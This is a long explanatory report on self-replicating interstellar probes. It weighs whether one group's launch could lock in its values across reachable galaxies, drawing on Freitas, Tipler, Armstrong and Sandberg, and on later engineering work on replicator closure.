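# Launching self-replicating space probes before humanity has decided what it wants

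## What a self-replicating probe is and why its launch might be final

A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, is a spacecraft that can build more spacecraft like itself. When it reaches another star, it lands machinery on a moon or an asteroid, digs up local material and makes copies, which leave for other stars and do the same. The probe consists of a replicator, which is the part that lands and copies itself, and whatever it needs to travel and to slow down on arrival. Nobody has built one. Engineers and astronomers have discussed the idea since the 1970s, mostly as a cheap way to explore the Galaxy and because it raises the question of why no alien machines seem to have arrived here.

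One group, such as a government, a company or a religious movement, might become able to launch a self-replicating probe before the rest of humanity has agreed what to do with distant stars, or whether to leave them alone. The probe's copies would spread from star to star and build whatever their instructions specify. If no one could later stop, overtake or change them, that group would have decided for everybody, including people not yet born. The decision may affect more than one galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated that a civilisation using a small part of its sun's output could send probes to every galaxy still within reach.

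### Von Neumann's machine and Freitas's probe

The theory of self-copying machines is older than the proposal to send them into space. In lectures in 1948 and 1949, according to Universe Today, the mathematician John von Neumann described a machine that takes parts from a stockroom and builds copies of itself by following a program on a memory tape. This seems to lead to an infinite regress. A machine that copies itself needs a description of itself, and if that description is part of the machine, it must include a description of the description, and so on.

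Von Neumann escaped the regress by using the tape twice. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes two schemes. In the simpler one, the machine is a pattern on a grid, made up of a box of 80 by 400 squares and a tail of 150,000 squares. The tail is the tape, and it holds coded instructions that describe only the box. The machine first follows these instructions to organise the inert squares around it into a second box. Then it copies the tail, as one might photocopy a page without reading it, and attaches the copy to the new box to complete the second machine.

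A machine of this kind can build anything for which it has materials and a program, including a copy of itself. Tipler, whose argument comes below, called it a universal constructor, in a passage that Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes* reproduces. This generality matters as much as the copying does to whether a launch is final, because the probe brings an entire industry to the far star, and the launcher's instructions determine what that industry makes.

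Robert Freitas turned the theory into a detailed probe design in a 1980 paper, the earliest known study to do so for an interstellar mission, according to Centauri Dreams' *Probing the Galaxy* (2022). He started from Project Daedalus, the British Interplanetary Society's design for an unmanned craft that would fly past Barnard's star. Freitas's probe, REPRO, had to stop there, which made it about 200 times as heavy. Fully fuelled, it would weigh 10.7 million tonnes, nearly all of it helium-3 and deuterium for its fusion engines. It would accelerate for four years to 12 per cent of the speed of light, coast for 43 years and brake for about four more.

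The payload weighed about 1,000 tonnes, and 443 tonnes of it was the replicator, which Freitas named SEED. SEED would land on a small moon of a gas giant and spend 500 years building a factory of about 350,000 tonnes, while balloons in the planet's atmosphere collected fuel. The factory would then produce one new REPRO every 500 years, so the first copy would be ready about a thousand years after the landing. Freitas calculated that SEED would need 390,000 years to build a starship using only the machines it had brought. The factory would be faster because it would grow before it started on starships. If it grew for twice as long, it could build three every two years.

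Freitas estimated that a REPRO would cost roughly 10<sup>14</sup> dollars, a hundred times his figure for Daedalus. As a way to test the design, he suggested that a civilisation could release one SEED in its own planetary system and collect starships a thousand years later. A civilisation willing to wait that long would pay only for the SEED's 443 tonnes of machinery, which would build the starships from the material of a local moon.

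In Freitas's design, each SEED would carry six complete copies of its instructions, bury three of them on the far side of the moon, and check the others against one another whenever it used them. He scaled REPRO up from the Daedalus figures to show that the idea was plausible, and said plainly that it was not a blueprint. Recent authors assume much faster copying. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, allows a few years at most for each round and finds that, with two offspring per probe, 24 generations would yield 424 billion probes, more than most estimates of the number of stars in the Galaxy. A launcher could also reduce the number of generations by sending many probes from one site to separate destinations. The number of destinations targeted directly, called the fan-out, matters because each round of copying is a chance for something to go wrong.

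### Tipler's argument and the hope of refusal

The idea became famous through an argument about aliens. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart reasoned that extraterrestrials do not exist, because if they did they would have had ample time to reach Earth, and they are not here. In 1980 the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler replaced Hart's colonists with self-replicating machines. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, calls this a major extension, since Hart had given robots a single sentence. Machines removed the objection about expense, because a civilisation would need to build only a few probes, enough for one to succeed in copying itself. The probes would then reach the rest of the Galaxy "with no further expense to the original species", as Tipler put it in a line quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026). He estimated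 that spreading through the whole Galaxy would take 300 million years, a small part of its age. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), he still assumed that expansion, once begun, never stops.

Much of the early criticism concerned money and motive. In Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982), a collection of readers' letters with Tipler's reply, the astronomer Frank Drake calculated that sending a probe of several hundred tons at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 10<sup>22</sup> joules, as much energy as the United States then produced in a century. Tipler answered that a slow probe, at a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, would cost between 3 and 30 billion dollars. A fast one would cost 10<sup>14</sup> dollars at the fuel prices of the day, but he expected raw materials to keep getting cheaper relative to wages. He thought that in 400 years, in an economy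 with ten to a hundred times as many people, paying for the fast probe would be about as hard as finding 1 to 100 billion dollars in 1982.

That forecast is based on two centuries of price data, and nobody should rely on it heavily. Its direction matters here because, in a large enough economy, part of a civilisation can carry out a project that once needed the whole of it.

Drake's better objection was to "the readiness to assume the possible to be the inevitable". A civilisation rich enough to send probes might prefer to spend its wealth at home. The physicist Gregory Benford added in the same pages that the probes would mutate, might compete with their makers for raw materials, and could even return to attack them. A prudent society would therefore keep any probes within a few hundred parsecs of home, where it could have some control over them.

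Carl Sagan and William Newman made the case against self-replicating probes in their 1983 paper, "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence". According to the summary in Wiley (2011), *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, they argued that a wise civilisation would never build such machines, because a single mutation might remove the limit on their reproduction and lead them to convert the whole Galaxy into copies of themselves. Tipler had already replied in his original paper that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and build in restrictions so deep that a mutated copy never works.

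Sagan and Newman's argument requires every civilisation to refuse to launch, at all times, whereas Tipler's requires only one to go ahead. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, reports that critics call such reliance on universal behaviour the "monocultural fallacy". The same asymmetry holds among human groups, since a thousand that refrain cannot offset one that launches. But human groups in one solar system might be able to agree on restraint and enforce it, which civilisations scattered over a galaxy have no means of doing.

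The argument about mutation leaves out the other problem, which is that a probe may work perfectly and still do harm because of whose instructions it follows. Wiley sets aside the deliberate release of a harmful replicator, reasonably, because both sides in the debate were asking only whether a well-meaning civilisation could trust its own machines. But if the launcher's intentions are the problem, Tipler's safeguards against error could make it worse. The better they protect the design, the more likely the launcher's intentions are to last, and the fewer chances anyone else has to change them.

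### Reachable universe, lock-in and the long reflection

How much could one launch affect? The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, and as Heyl, in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, observes, this limits where humans might ever go. The reachable universe consists of the galaxies at which something leaving now could eventually arrive. For a probe that keeps a constant speed u relative to the galaxies around it, the limit follows from an expression that Kipping uses for spreading fronts, with the end of the journey moved to the infinite future:

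$$\chi = \int_{\text{now}}^{\infty} \frac{u\,dt}{a(t)}$$

Here a(t) is the scale factor, which measures how far the universe has stretched compared with today, and χ is the distance the probe covers after dividing out that stretching. Because a(t) grows ever faster, each additional billion years of travel adds less to χ, which stays finite even if the probe never stops. When u equals c, the formula gives the distance to the cosmic event horizon. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places that horizon at a redshift of about 1.8, so light from galaxies there reaches us stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble telescope's deep images already lie beyond it. The distance is proportional to u, so a probe that maintains half the speed of light gets half as far as light would and can reach an eighth of the volume.

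Lock-in is a state in which some values or rules persist and can no longer be changed in practice. A galaxy full of machines that enforce one set of rules, repair themselves and take no orders would be locked in, whereas a constitution that takes a two-thirds majority to amend is not, even if it is rarely amended. In Kipping's mathematical model, which assumes a related kind of permanence, a galaxy passes from an untransformed state to a transformed one, either by itself or because a front from elsewhere sweeps over it, and never changes back. This assumption is suited to estimating how far such fronts would have spread by now, but whether real probes would behave that way is disputed.

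The alternative to lock-in is collective reflection, a long period in which humanity deliberates about its values before taking irreversible steps. Philosophers usually call this the long reflection. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), makes it the second of three phases. Humanity first reduces the risk of its own destruction to a low level, then reflects on what future would be best, and only then tries to achieve it. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), describes a stable world, safe from catastrophe, in which people can debate what a good life and a flourishing society would be. Both accounts require humanity to keep its options open, which means not acting on a wrong answer while it is still looking for the right one. Waiting has a drawback, because galaxies move out of reach in the meantime.

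### The argument, premise by premise

With these terms, the case for thinking that one launch might be final runs as follows.

1. Launching a self-replicating probe becomes affordable to a minority of humanity.
2. The rest cannot prevent that minority from launching.
3. Nobody can recall or disable the probes once they are on their way.
4. Nobody can overtake them with probes launched later.
5. The values that the launcher built in persist at the destinations.
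6. What humanity loses as a result matters.

Premise 1 is about what a launch would cost and who would have the means. Much depends on whether a launcher needs a Dyson swarm, a large collection of solar collectors orbiting the sun and capturing much of its light, or could manage with far less. As Drake warned, the fact that a minority could launch does not show that any minority would want to. Premise 2 could be false even if launches became cheap, since the growth in wealth and technology that lets a small group launch a probe would also give everyone else better ways to watch and stop that group.

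Wiley notes that probes can continue their mission after the society that sent them has died, and a machine that needs nothing from home is hard to influence or recall. Ellery, though, expects senders to broadcast improved designs to probes already in place. A channel that can carry those designs can also carry an order to stop, provided that the launcher built one and did not keep sole control of it. Premise 4 concerns speed. A later, faster probe could overtake an early, slow one, and this possibility disappears only at technological maturity, when further research brings little or no improvement.

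Premise 5 can fail without benefiting the rest of humanity. If the copies drifted from their instructions, the launcher's values would not be locked in, but machines that nobody could control might still occupy the stars. The premise can also fail if other people arrive and take over, but that is unlikely under defence dominance, where holding a settled star system is much easier than conquering it.

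Engineering cannot settle the last premise. A single REPRO would use very few resources. Freitas estimated that a typical gas giant holds enough fuel for about ten trillion of them. He still expected that humanity would try to destroy an alien craft it found working on one of Jupiter's moons without permission. The loss would come from what the replicators went on to build, and from their ruling out whatever humanity would have chosen once it had finished deliberating. If humanity would have chosen much the same, or would have wanted many groups to settle the stars in their own ways, the loss might be small.

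The full conclusion depends on all six premises. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all six together a chance of about 26 per cent. Any one of them can be false while the others are true, so this report examines each separately below.

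## The energy and time needed to send probes to every reachable galaxy

Premise 1 is that a minority of humanity could eventually have the resources for a launch. *Eternity in six hours*, which Kipping describes as a study of the energy needed to travel between galaxies, helps estimate what a launch would require. Its main result is that solar collectors surrounding the sun could gather enough energy in about six hours to send probes to 762 million galaxies at 80% of the speed of light.

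The result describes a whole civilisation acting together. Armstrong and Sandberg ask the reader to assume "a collective burning desire to colonise the universe", although they think such a focus on one goal is unlikely, and they don't list groups that might go alone until near the end of the paper. A single group would want to know what it takes to reach one galaxy. This can be calculated from the same figures, and it is quite different from what it takes to reach every galaxy.

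*Eternity in six hours* uses exploratory engineering, the design of things that known physics allows but that nobody can yet build. It relies on two broad assumptions: that humans will eventually be able to copy whatever nature does, including self-replication and intelligence, and that machines can perform any task people can. The published abstract therefore states its conclusions "given certain technological assumptions, such as improved automation".

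### A replicator of 30 grams

Everything else in the calculation scales with the mass of the replicator. "Eternity in Six Hours" takes its upper bound from Freitas's 1980 design, rounded to 500 tonnes. Its lower bound is a hypothetical molecular assembler of about 4 × 10<sup>-18</sup> kg, which nobody knows how to make. These bounds differ by 23 orders of magnitude, so the paper looks to nature for a figure between them. The bacterium *E. coli* copies itself at 5 × 10<sup>-16</sup> kg, and an acorn weighing about a gram grows into an oak that uses sunlight to make more acorns.

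A replicator on an asteroid would have to move about, place its first solar collectors and extract metals from rock, so "Eternity in Six Hours" allows it 30 grams, including its manipulator arms and the AI that runs it. Memory would take up little of this. DNA stores about 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits per gram, so all the data in the human world, an estimated 2.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits, could be stored in less than three grams.

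The acorn is a generous comparison, because it takes carbon from the air and water from the ground, and an asteroid has no air or rain. In his 2018 talk *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, Armstrong said that many people find 30 grams ridiculous, but that he could not tell whether they meant ridiculously high or ridiculously low.

### The rocket equation

A probe arriving near the speed of light has to lose that speed before it can land. Fixed machinery at home can do the accelerating, but the brakes have to travel with the probe. The authors chose rockets for this, as the most conventional option, and used the relativistic rocket equation:

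$$\Delta v = c\,\tanh\left(\frac{I_{sp}}{c}\,\ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}\right)$$

Here Δv is the speed that the probe must lose, m<sub>0</sub> is its mass when braking begins, m<sub>1</sub> is the mass of the replicator that remains at the end, and I<sub>sp</sub>/c is the speed of the exhaust as a fraction of c. Solving for the masses shows why the equation is so unforgiving:

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = \exp\left(\frac{\operatorname{artanh}(\Delta v/c)}{I_{sp}/c}\right)$$

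The fuel needed for braking grows exponentially with the inverse of the exhaust speed, because the rocket must also slow down the fuel it has not yet burned. Exhaust speed depends on η, the share of the fuel's mass that the engine turns into energy, through I<sub>sp</sub>/c = √(2η − η²). Fission converts less than a thousandth of its fuel's mass and fusion about four thousandths. After setting aside 5 per cent of each rocket for its structure, the authors calculate exhaust speeds of 0.040c for fission, 0.084c for fusion and 0.567c for antimatter.

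They then match each engine to a speed it can handle. To bring a 30-gram replicator to rest from 0.5c, a fission rocket needs a starting mass of 31.1 tonnes, which they round up to 35. Fusion from 0.8c needs 13.6 tonnes, rounded to 15, and antimatter from 0.99c needs 3.2 kg, rounded to 5. A fission rocket that had to stop from 0.99c instead would need a starting mass of 2.9 × 10<sup>27</sup> kg, about one and a half times the mass of Jupiter.

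*Eternity in Six Hours* names rocket efficiency as one of the two most vulnerable parts of its design. It assumes that fission can reach 90 per cent of its theoretical yield, but puts current reactor designs at somewhat over 50 per cent. At 50 per cent, the fission probe would weigh about 3,450 tonnes instead of 31. (Calculations without a named source, here and below, are this report's own.) Sandberg told Muehlhauser, in *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, that halving a rocket's efficiency squares the ratio of starting mass to payload. That holds if "efficiency" means exhaust speed. The fusion probe would then grow from 13.6 tonnes to about 6 million, and the time needed to power the launches from six hours to about 280 years.

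Even that is a short time for a civilisation with a Dyson swarm. Sandberg thought it practically irrelevant whether the launch took six hours or 15 years. But he said that if the payloads were 500-tonne replicators, a fusion engine 45 per cent less efficient would make the launch take a billion years.

The paper does not discuss whether the fuel would last the journey. Its fusion reaction burns tritium, half of which decays in about 12 years. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, but a probe at 0.5c would cover only about 400 million light-years in that time, a tenth of the distance planned in the paper. Probes could perhaps breed fresh fuel from longer-lived elements near their destination, but the extra machinery would add weight to a design whose appeal is its lightness.

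Other ways of braking could make the rockets unnecessary. A magnetic sail is a superconducting loop whose field pushes against the thin gas between the stars. Sandberg cites work by Dana Andrews and Robert Zubrin implying that one could slow a probe from 0.99c to ordinary interplanetary speeds in about two centuries. Armstrong credits the engineer Eric Drexler with the idea that part of the probe could fly on and fire the payload backwards from a gun, or push it with a laser, so the payload wouldn't have to carry fuel. Armstrong took a long time to believe that this escapes the rocket equation, but says the calculations support it. If any of these methods works, probes would need far less fuel than the paper assumes.

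### Dust, and how many probes to send

At such speeds a speck of dust acts like a bomb. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine an unshielded probe that can survive a grenade blast, about 800 kilojoules, and repair the damage. At 0.99c a grain of 1.46 × 10<sup>-12</sup> kg carries that much energy, and at the usual density of rock such a grain is about a hundredth of a millimetre across. Their remedy is to send spares. For one probe to arrive on average, the launcher must send

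$$R = \exp(dA\rho)$$

probes, where d is the distance, A is the area that the probe presents to the dust ahead, and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. They set A at one square centimetre and ρ at 2.79 × 10<sup>-28</sup> per cubic centimetre, which is one dangerous grain in a cube about 15,000 km on a side. The greatest distance is 4.09 gigaparsecs, or 13.3 billion light-years (the preprint once prints "megaParsecs" by mistake). According to Sandberg's interview with Muehlhauser, the range of a single probe is 1,194 megaparsecs, the distance over which about 37 per cent survive. The farthest galaxies are 3.42 times as far away, and e<sup>3.42</sup> is 30.7. The authors round this up to 40 probes per galaxy "to guarantee that one arrives".

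If each probe sent to the farthest galaxies has a 1 in 30.7 chance of arriving, sending 40 to a galaxy gives about a 73 per cent chance that at least one gets through, and a 99 per cent chance would require about 140. Probes sent to nearer galaxies are much more likely to arrive, so if the galaxies are spread evenly, sending 40 to each would reach roughly nine in ten of them.

The density of the dust is a bigger problem, because nobody has measured it. *Eternity in six hours* takes its figure for the total mass of large grains from *A Direct Upper Limit on the Density of Cosmological Dust*, for which Petric, Telis and colleagues pointed the Chandra X-ray telescope at one distant quasar for about 25 hours. Dust along the way would have scattered some of the X-rays into a halo around the quasar. They found no halo, and concluded that large-grained dust makes up less than two millionths of the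 critical density, the average density at which space is flat. This is an upper limit, so using it as the actual density is cautious. But it assumes grains of about one micron, and the grains that would destroy a probe at 0.99c are about ten times as wide. To estimate how many of these larger grains there are, *Eternity in six hours* extends a formula for dust inside the Milky Way up to grains of a centimetre. It also notes that most models of interstellar dust include no grains much larger than one micron. If the same is true of intergalactic dust, almost every probe would arrive.

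The density of dangerous grains could also be higher than they assume. Because the density is in the exponent, ten times as many dangerous grains would raise R for the farthest galaxies from about 31 to 31<sup>10</sup>, or about 10<sup>15</sup>. Such an increase would not be absurd. *Combined constraints on intergalactic dust* (Johansson and Mörtsell, 2012) lists estimates for all intergalactic dust of between one and ten millionths of the critical density, and the upper end is five times the assumed figure. If the dangerous grains rose in proportion, each of the farthest galaxies would need about 27 million probes. *Cosmological X-ray Scattering from Intergalactic Dust* (2012) cites a looser limit that allows at least 35 times the assumed figure, and at that density sending spares would be hopeless.

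More recent observations have not settled how much dangerous dust a probe would meet. *A Detection of Circumgalactic Dust at Megaparsec Scales with Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes the amount of dust outside galaxies as comparable to the amount inside them. *A First Measurement of Circumgalactic Dust Reddening* (Crenshaw, McQuinn and Werk, 2026) used data from the new Rubin Observatory to trace dust from about 10 kiloparsecs to a megaparsec around galaxies. It found that the dust gets steeply denser towards the centre, so a probe would meet the densest dust near the end of its journey. Both studies detect dust by how it reddens light from objects behind it. Grains wider than a few tenths of a micron dim all colours about equally, so this method barely detects the grains that could destroy a probe.

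The paper warns that with ten times as much large-grained dust, "reaching outside the local group would become problematic", but its own formula gives a less pessimistic result. Doubling the dust halves a probe's range, so ten times the dust leaves a range of about 119 megaparsecs. According to Sandberg, the whole local supercluster is only 33 megaparsecs across. With 40 probes per target, about five million galaxies would still be within range. That much dust would rule out reaching every galaxy, but it would make little difference to a launcher satisfied with a few million.

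The assumed area of one square centimetre needs more scrutiny than it has received. Since A multiplies ρ, a probe with ten times the area faces the same odds as one flying through ten times the dust. A 5 kg probe with the density of water could just about have an area that small if it were a needle 50 metres long. At the same density, the 15-tonne fusion probe would have to be 150 km long. Sandberg concedes that a long enough needle starts to be hit from the side. The paper sets R below 2 for the slower probes and sends only two to each galaxy, which makes sense for a needle but not for anything shaped like a spacecraft.

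The heavier probes would therefore need shields. Sandberg said that he and his colleagues had done an informal, unpublished analysis, and thought that anyone able to build with atomic precision could make shields good enough for interstellar flight. When Muehlhauser asked which further research would help most, Sandberg said the highest priority was learning how common the large grains are.

### Getting out of the Milky Way

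Sandberg estimates that dust is up to a few million times denser within galaxies than between them, which cuts a fast probe's range inside a galaxy to about a thousand parsecs, or 3,300 light-years. Most of the Milky Way's dust lies in a disc around 3,000 light-years thick, and the sun is close to the middle of it. A probe that leaves at right angles to the disc has about 1,500 light-years of it to cross and has a fair chance of getting through, but one that leaves along the disc may have tens of thousands of light-years to cross, and sending spares will not get it through.

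For this reason, Armstrong and Sandberg concede that launching at the whole universe directly from the sun may not be feasible. They suggest a few staging points several kiloparsecs outside the Galaxy. A first probe would fly there, presumably more slowly, since dust is much less dangerous below about 0.1c. It would then build collectors and launchers and send out the fast probes from space clear of dust. Armstrong treats this as a small technical detail that affects only some of the targets.

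The delay is small on a cosmic scale. At 0.1c, a journey of three kiloparsecs takes about 100,000 years. But the six hours mean something different in the staged version, because most of the launch would take place far from the sun, long after its planners had died, and machines would carry it out.

### Taking Mercury apart

The authors propose to power the full launch with a Dyson swarm built from the planet Mercury. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would amount to 3.92 kg per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Most of the swarm would be thin mirrors that concentrate sunlight on engines or solar cells. *Ground to Dust* (2025), a study of how such swarms decay, calls an orbiting swarm feasible and compares the satellite constellations now around Earth to its earliest stage.

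Mercury can be dismantled quickly because solar panels power the mines, the mines supply material for more collectors, and those collectors beam power back to the mines. "Eternity in Six Hours" starts with one square kilometre of panels on Mercury's surface and assumes that a third of the sunlight becomes usable energy. A tenth of that energy lifts material off the planet, at nine megajoules per kilogram, and half of the material becomes collectors. The paper allows five years for processing the material and moving it into orbit.

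With these figures, the first square kilometre of collectors yields about three gigawatts, which lifts 34 kg of material off the planet every second. Over five years, that is enough to make about 680 square kilometres of collectors, and each square kilometre can then do the same. Six rounds take 30 years, close to the paper's more careful result of 31 years and 85 days. Most of the planet's material is removed in the last four years. Armstrong says the main assumption is that collectors can power the production of more collectors, and that if they can, even inefficiently, the details hardly matter.

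Heat would probably slow the disassembly of Mercury. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the blogger thequantummilkman calculates that if all the sun's power ended up as heat on Mercury, the surface would have to reach 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. The rock and iron melt at around 2,000 kelvin, and the most heat-resistant solid known melts at about 4,000. On this estimate, the machinery reaches its heat limit after about two decades, and the rest of the work takes decades to millennia longer than the paper allows. The objection looks sound, and it would apply to any plan that concentrates most of a star's output on one small planet.

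A launch does not need the whole swarm of solar collectors, though a smaller swarm would take proportionally longer. With a swarm a millionth of the size, the antimatter launch to every reachable galaxy would take about 260 years instead of a little over two hours, and an asteroid some 60 km across would supply the material. Armstrong expects that builders would use large asteroids and thinner collectors, and leave Mercury intact.

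### The bill for every galaxy

The distance that a probe can cover depends on its speed more steeply than the constant-speed formula in the previous section suggests, because these probes coast and the expansion of space slows them. With the scale factor a set to 1 today, the geodesic equations in *Eternity in six hours* give a probe launched at v<sub>0</sub> the later speed

$$\frac{v}{c} = \frac{p}{\sqrt{p^2 + a^2}}, \qquad p = \frac{v_0/c}{\sqrt{1-(v_0/c)^2}}$$

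By the time the universe has doubled in scale, a probe launched at 0.5c has slowed to 0.28c, while one launched at 0.99c still moves at 0.96c. The slower probe therefore gets only 30 per cent as far. Combining these distances with an estimate of 170 billion bright galaxies in the observable universe gives the number of target galaxies.

| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter | No rocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
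| Launch speed | 0.5c | 0.8c | 0.99c | 0.99c |
| Launch mass | 35 t | 15 t | 5 kg | 1 kg |
| Galaxies reached | 116 million | 762 million | 4.13 billion | 4.13 billion |
| Probes per galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Launch time, 30-gram replicator | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2 hours 20 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Launch time, 500-tonne replicator | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years | 754 years |

The times assume that the swarm captures a third of the sun's output and that the launchers lose half the energy they receive. The preprint gives the kinetic energy of the 1 kg probe as 5.47 × 10<sup>18</sup> joules, but its totals match 5.47 × 10<sup>17</sup>, which is also the correct value for the probe's mass and speed.

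The probes without rockets rely on cosmic expansion to slow them down. A probe launched at 0.99c would need almost 70 billion years to slow to 0.1c. The authors suggest this method only for the most distant galaxies.

The six-hour figure measures energy and is a poor guide to how long the launches would take. To finish the antimatter launch in the time shown, the launchers would have to fire 20 million probes every second. The longer times for heavy replicators would require the swarm to last for centuries or millennia. *Dust to Dust* (2026) points out that large swarms destroy themselves without maintenance, so someone or something would have to maintain the swarm throughout.

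After arrival, each replicator would build a swarm of its own and send probes to the stars around it. Each would send so many that two or three generations of copying could reach nearly every star. Aiming the first probes at clusters or superclusters, and spreading out from there, could cut the energy by a further factor of a hundred or a thousand.

### The price of one galaxy

A minority has no need to reach four billion galaxies. For a single galaxy at the far edge of the antimatter probes' range, the paper's figures call for 40 probes. Each has a kinetic energy of 2.74 × 10<sup>18</sup> joules and carries fuel worth another 0.45 × 10<sup>18</sup>. Applying the paper's 50 per cent efficiency to both gives, by the report's own arithmetic,

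$$E = \frac{40 \times (2.74 + 0.45) \times 10^{18}}{0.5} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{20}\ \text{J}$$

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* gives the world's total energy supply in 2025 as just over 600 exajoules, or 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> joules. Sending probes to one distant galaxy would therefore take about 43 per cent of a year's supply, or roughly five months' worth. A nearby galaxy needs hardly any spare probes, and sending a single probe would take about 1 per cent of a year's supply.

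Panels on Mercury covering a square about 50 km on a side would collect the energy for all 40 probes in a year, so no Dyson swarm is necessary. In the paper's growth model, the collectors reach that area between ten and eleven years after the first square kilometre starts operating. By then, the miners have removed less than a hundred-billionth of the planet, and Mercury's heat limit does not limit the work.

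The calculation assumes, however, that factories could make antimatter at 50 per cent efficiency, which is far beyond present-day accelerators. At 1 per cent efficiency, the 40 probes would need more than three years of the world's energy supply. The antimatter must also stay contained for billions of years, and Sandberg lists long-term energy storage among the problems that still need study.

Building the launcher may be even harder than supplying the energy. The paper proposes coilguns, which use a series of electromagnets to accelerate a projectile without touching it. To reach 0.99c in a gun as long as the distance from Earth to the sun, a probe would have to withstand about 370,000 times Earth's gravity. Limiting the acceleration to 10,000 times Earth's gravity would make the gun longer than the distance from the sun to Neptune. The paper does not estimate what the gun would cost. Sandberg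 told Muehlhauser that launchers of this kind look "feasible but cumbersome", and that lasers might do better.

The energy needed also depends on the replicator's mass, assumed here to be 30 grams. With a 500-tonne replicator, every mass in the calculation would be about 17 million times larger, and reaching the same distant galaxy would require as much energy as the world, at its present rate, supplies in some seven million years. A complete Dyson swarm could produce that in 34 seconds, but nobody without a large part of one could launch such a probe.

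## Whether such machines can be built, and what the empty sky suggests

Every energy figure so far depends on the replicator working. Engineers can test that assumption by comparing what a self-copying machine would have to do with what machines do now. Astronomers can approach it by asking why nobody else's probes have come here if such probes are possible.

### What a machine needs in order to copy itself

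A replicator on an asteroid has to dig up rock, concentrate the useful minerals and turn them into pure metals, glass and plastics. It has to shape these into parts, some accurate to thousandths of a millimetre, make its own computer chips and put everything together. It also has to repair the machines that do this work, including the ones that do the repairs.

Engineers use "closure" to mean the share of its own parts that a system can make. A replicator with 100 per cent closure can keep copying itself as long as it finds rock and energy, but one with 99 per cent closure stops when its supply of the remaining 1 per cent runs out. Engineers call the parts it cannot make "vitamins", after the nutrients that a body needs in small amounts but cannot make itself.

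Within the solar system, the missing parts might not matter much at first. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) describes nearly full closure as vastly easier than full closure, because making chips takes heavy equipment that would tie up much of a young industry's resources. Earth could send the chips instead, but the shipments would grow exponentially if the industry did. Near another star, a replicator could not rely on shipments, so it would have to make its chips or bring them along.

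Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, worked out how far a designer could get with technology that exists or nearly does. Their probe weighs less than 100 kg, with a body the size of a very large suitcase and 18 square metres of solar panels. Its robotic arm scoops up asteroid material. The probe mixes metal powder from metallic asteroids with an organic binder from carbon-rich ones, and a 5 kg printer shapes the resulting "metal clay" into parts. Heat then burns off the binder and fuses the metal, and the arm assembles the parts.

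The probe could make about 47 kg of itself, mainly frames and the mechanical parts of its mining and printing equipment. Another 23 kg, including the chips, sensors, radios and solar cells, would have to come from Earth. Borgue and Hein therefore put the replicated share at roughly 70 per cent. Printers for electronics exist, but they weigh more than 100 kg and are themselves hard to print. At 23 kg per copy, a million probes would need 23,000 tonnes of parts from Earth.

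The design also limits the probe to the solar system, because the probe runs on sunlight and asteroids contain too little uranium to use instead. Borgue and Hein left some of the navigation to people on Earth, since they judged that the AI of 2020 could not run a large automated factory. That judgement became outdated quickly, because AI has improved enormously since then. Progress on the parts that the probe cannot make has been much slower.

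### Motors and vacuum tubes

Ellery tries to shorten the list of missing parts by choosing parts that are easier to make. He argues that diggers, pumps, robot arms and printers are all arrangements of electric motors controlled by electronics. A printer that could make motors and electronics from asteroid material could therefore make any of these machines, including another printer.

He proposes vacuum tubes for the electronics. These are the glass valves of early radios and computers, and they need only a few materials, such as tungsten, nickel and fused silica. Because tubes are bulky, he would wire them into analogue neural networks, which he expects to be more compact than a conventional digital computer. They would have to be far more compact, because at one gram per tube, a controller with a billion switches would weigh 1,000 tonnes, more than twice as much as Freitas's whole replicator.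 Modern chips contain many billions of switches.

Ellery keeps the list of raw materials short and chooses processes that serve several purposes. Iron, nickel and cobalt each react with carbon monoxide under different conditions (nickel at 55°C and ordinary pressure, iron at 175°C and 100 times that pressure), so one kind of reactor can separate all three. An electric current in molten calcium chloride at 900 to 1,000°C can remove the oxygen from metal oxides and leave a powder ready for printing. Silicone plastics would insulate the wires. A machine that can make all its parts can also replace them, so repair would require nothing extra.

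Laboratory work is a long way behind this plan. By 2022 Ellery's group had not printed a vacuum tube. In *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (2025), Ellery, Elaskri and colleagues describe a working motor with a rotor of iron-filled plastic, printed magnets and coils made from layers of copper. They used commercial materials and assembled the motor by hand, and it performed poorly because they could not pack the copper windings tightly enough. They regard the motor as a significant step towards self-replicating machines. It is a step, but it seems premature to call such machines "imminent", as Ellery did in the title of his 2022 paper.

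### A metallurgist's objection

Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, argued that the hardest part of the scheme is mining local material and building a copy of the probe, a step that usually gets a single sentence. Peter Marinko, who has spent his career in metallurgy and industrial process engineering, begins his objection with ore. On Earth, processing plants concentrate minerals by letting heavy grains settle or by floating minerals in water. An asteroid has very little gravity and no liquid water or air. Magnets and electric fields might separate the grains, but nobody has demonstrated this on an industrial scale, and both methods work badly on fine, charged, clinging dust.

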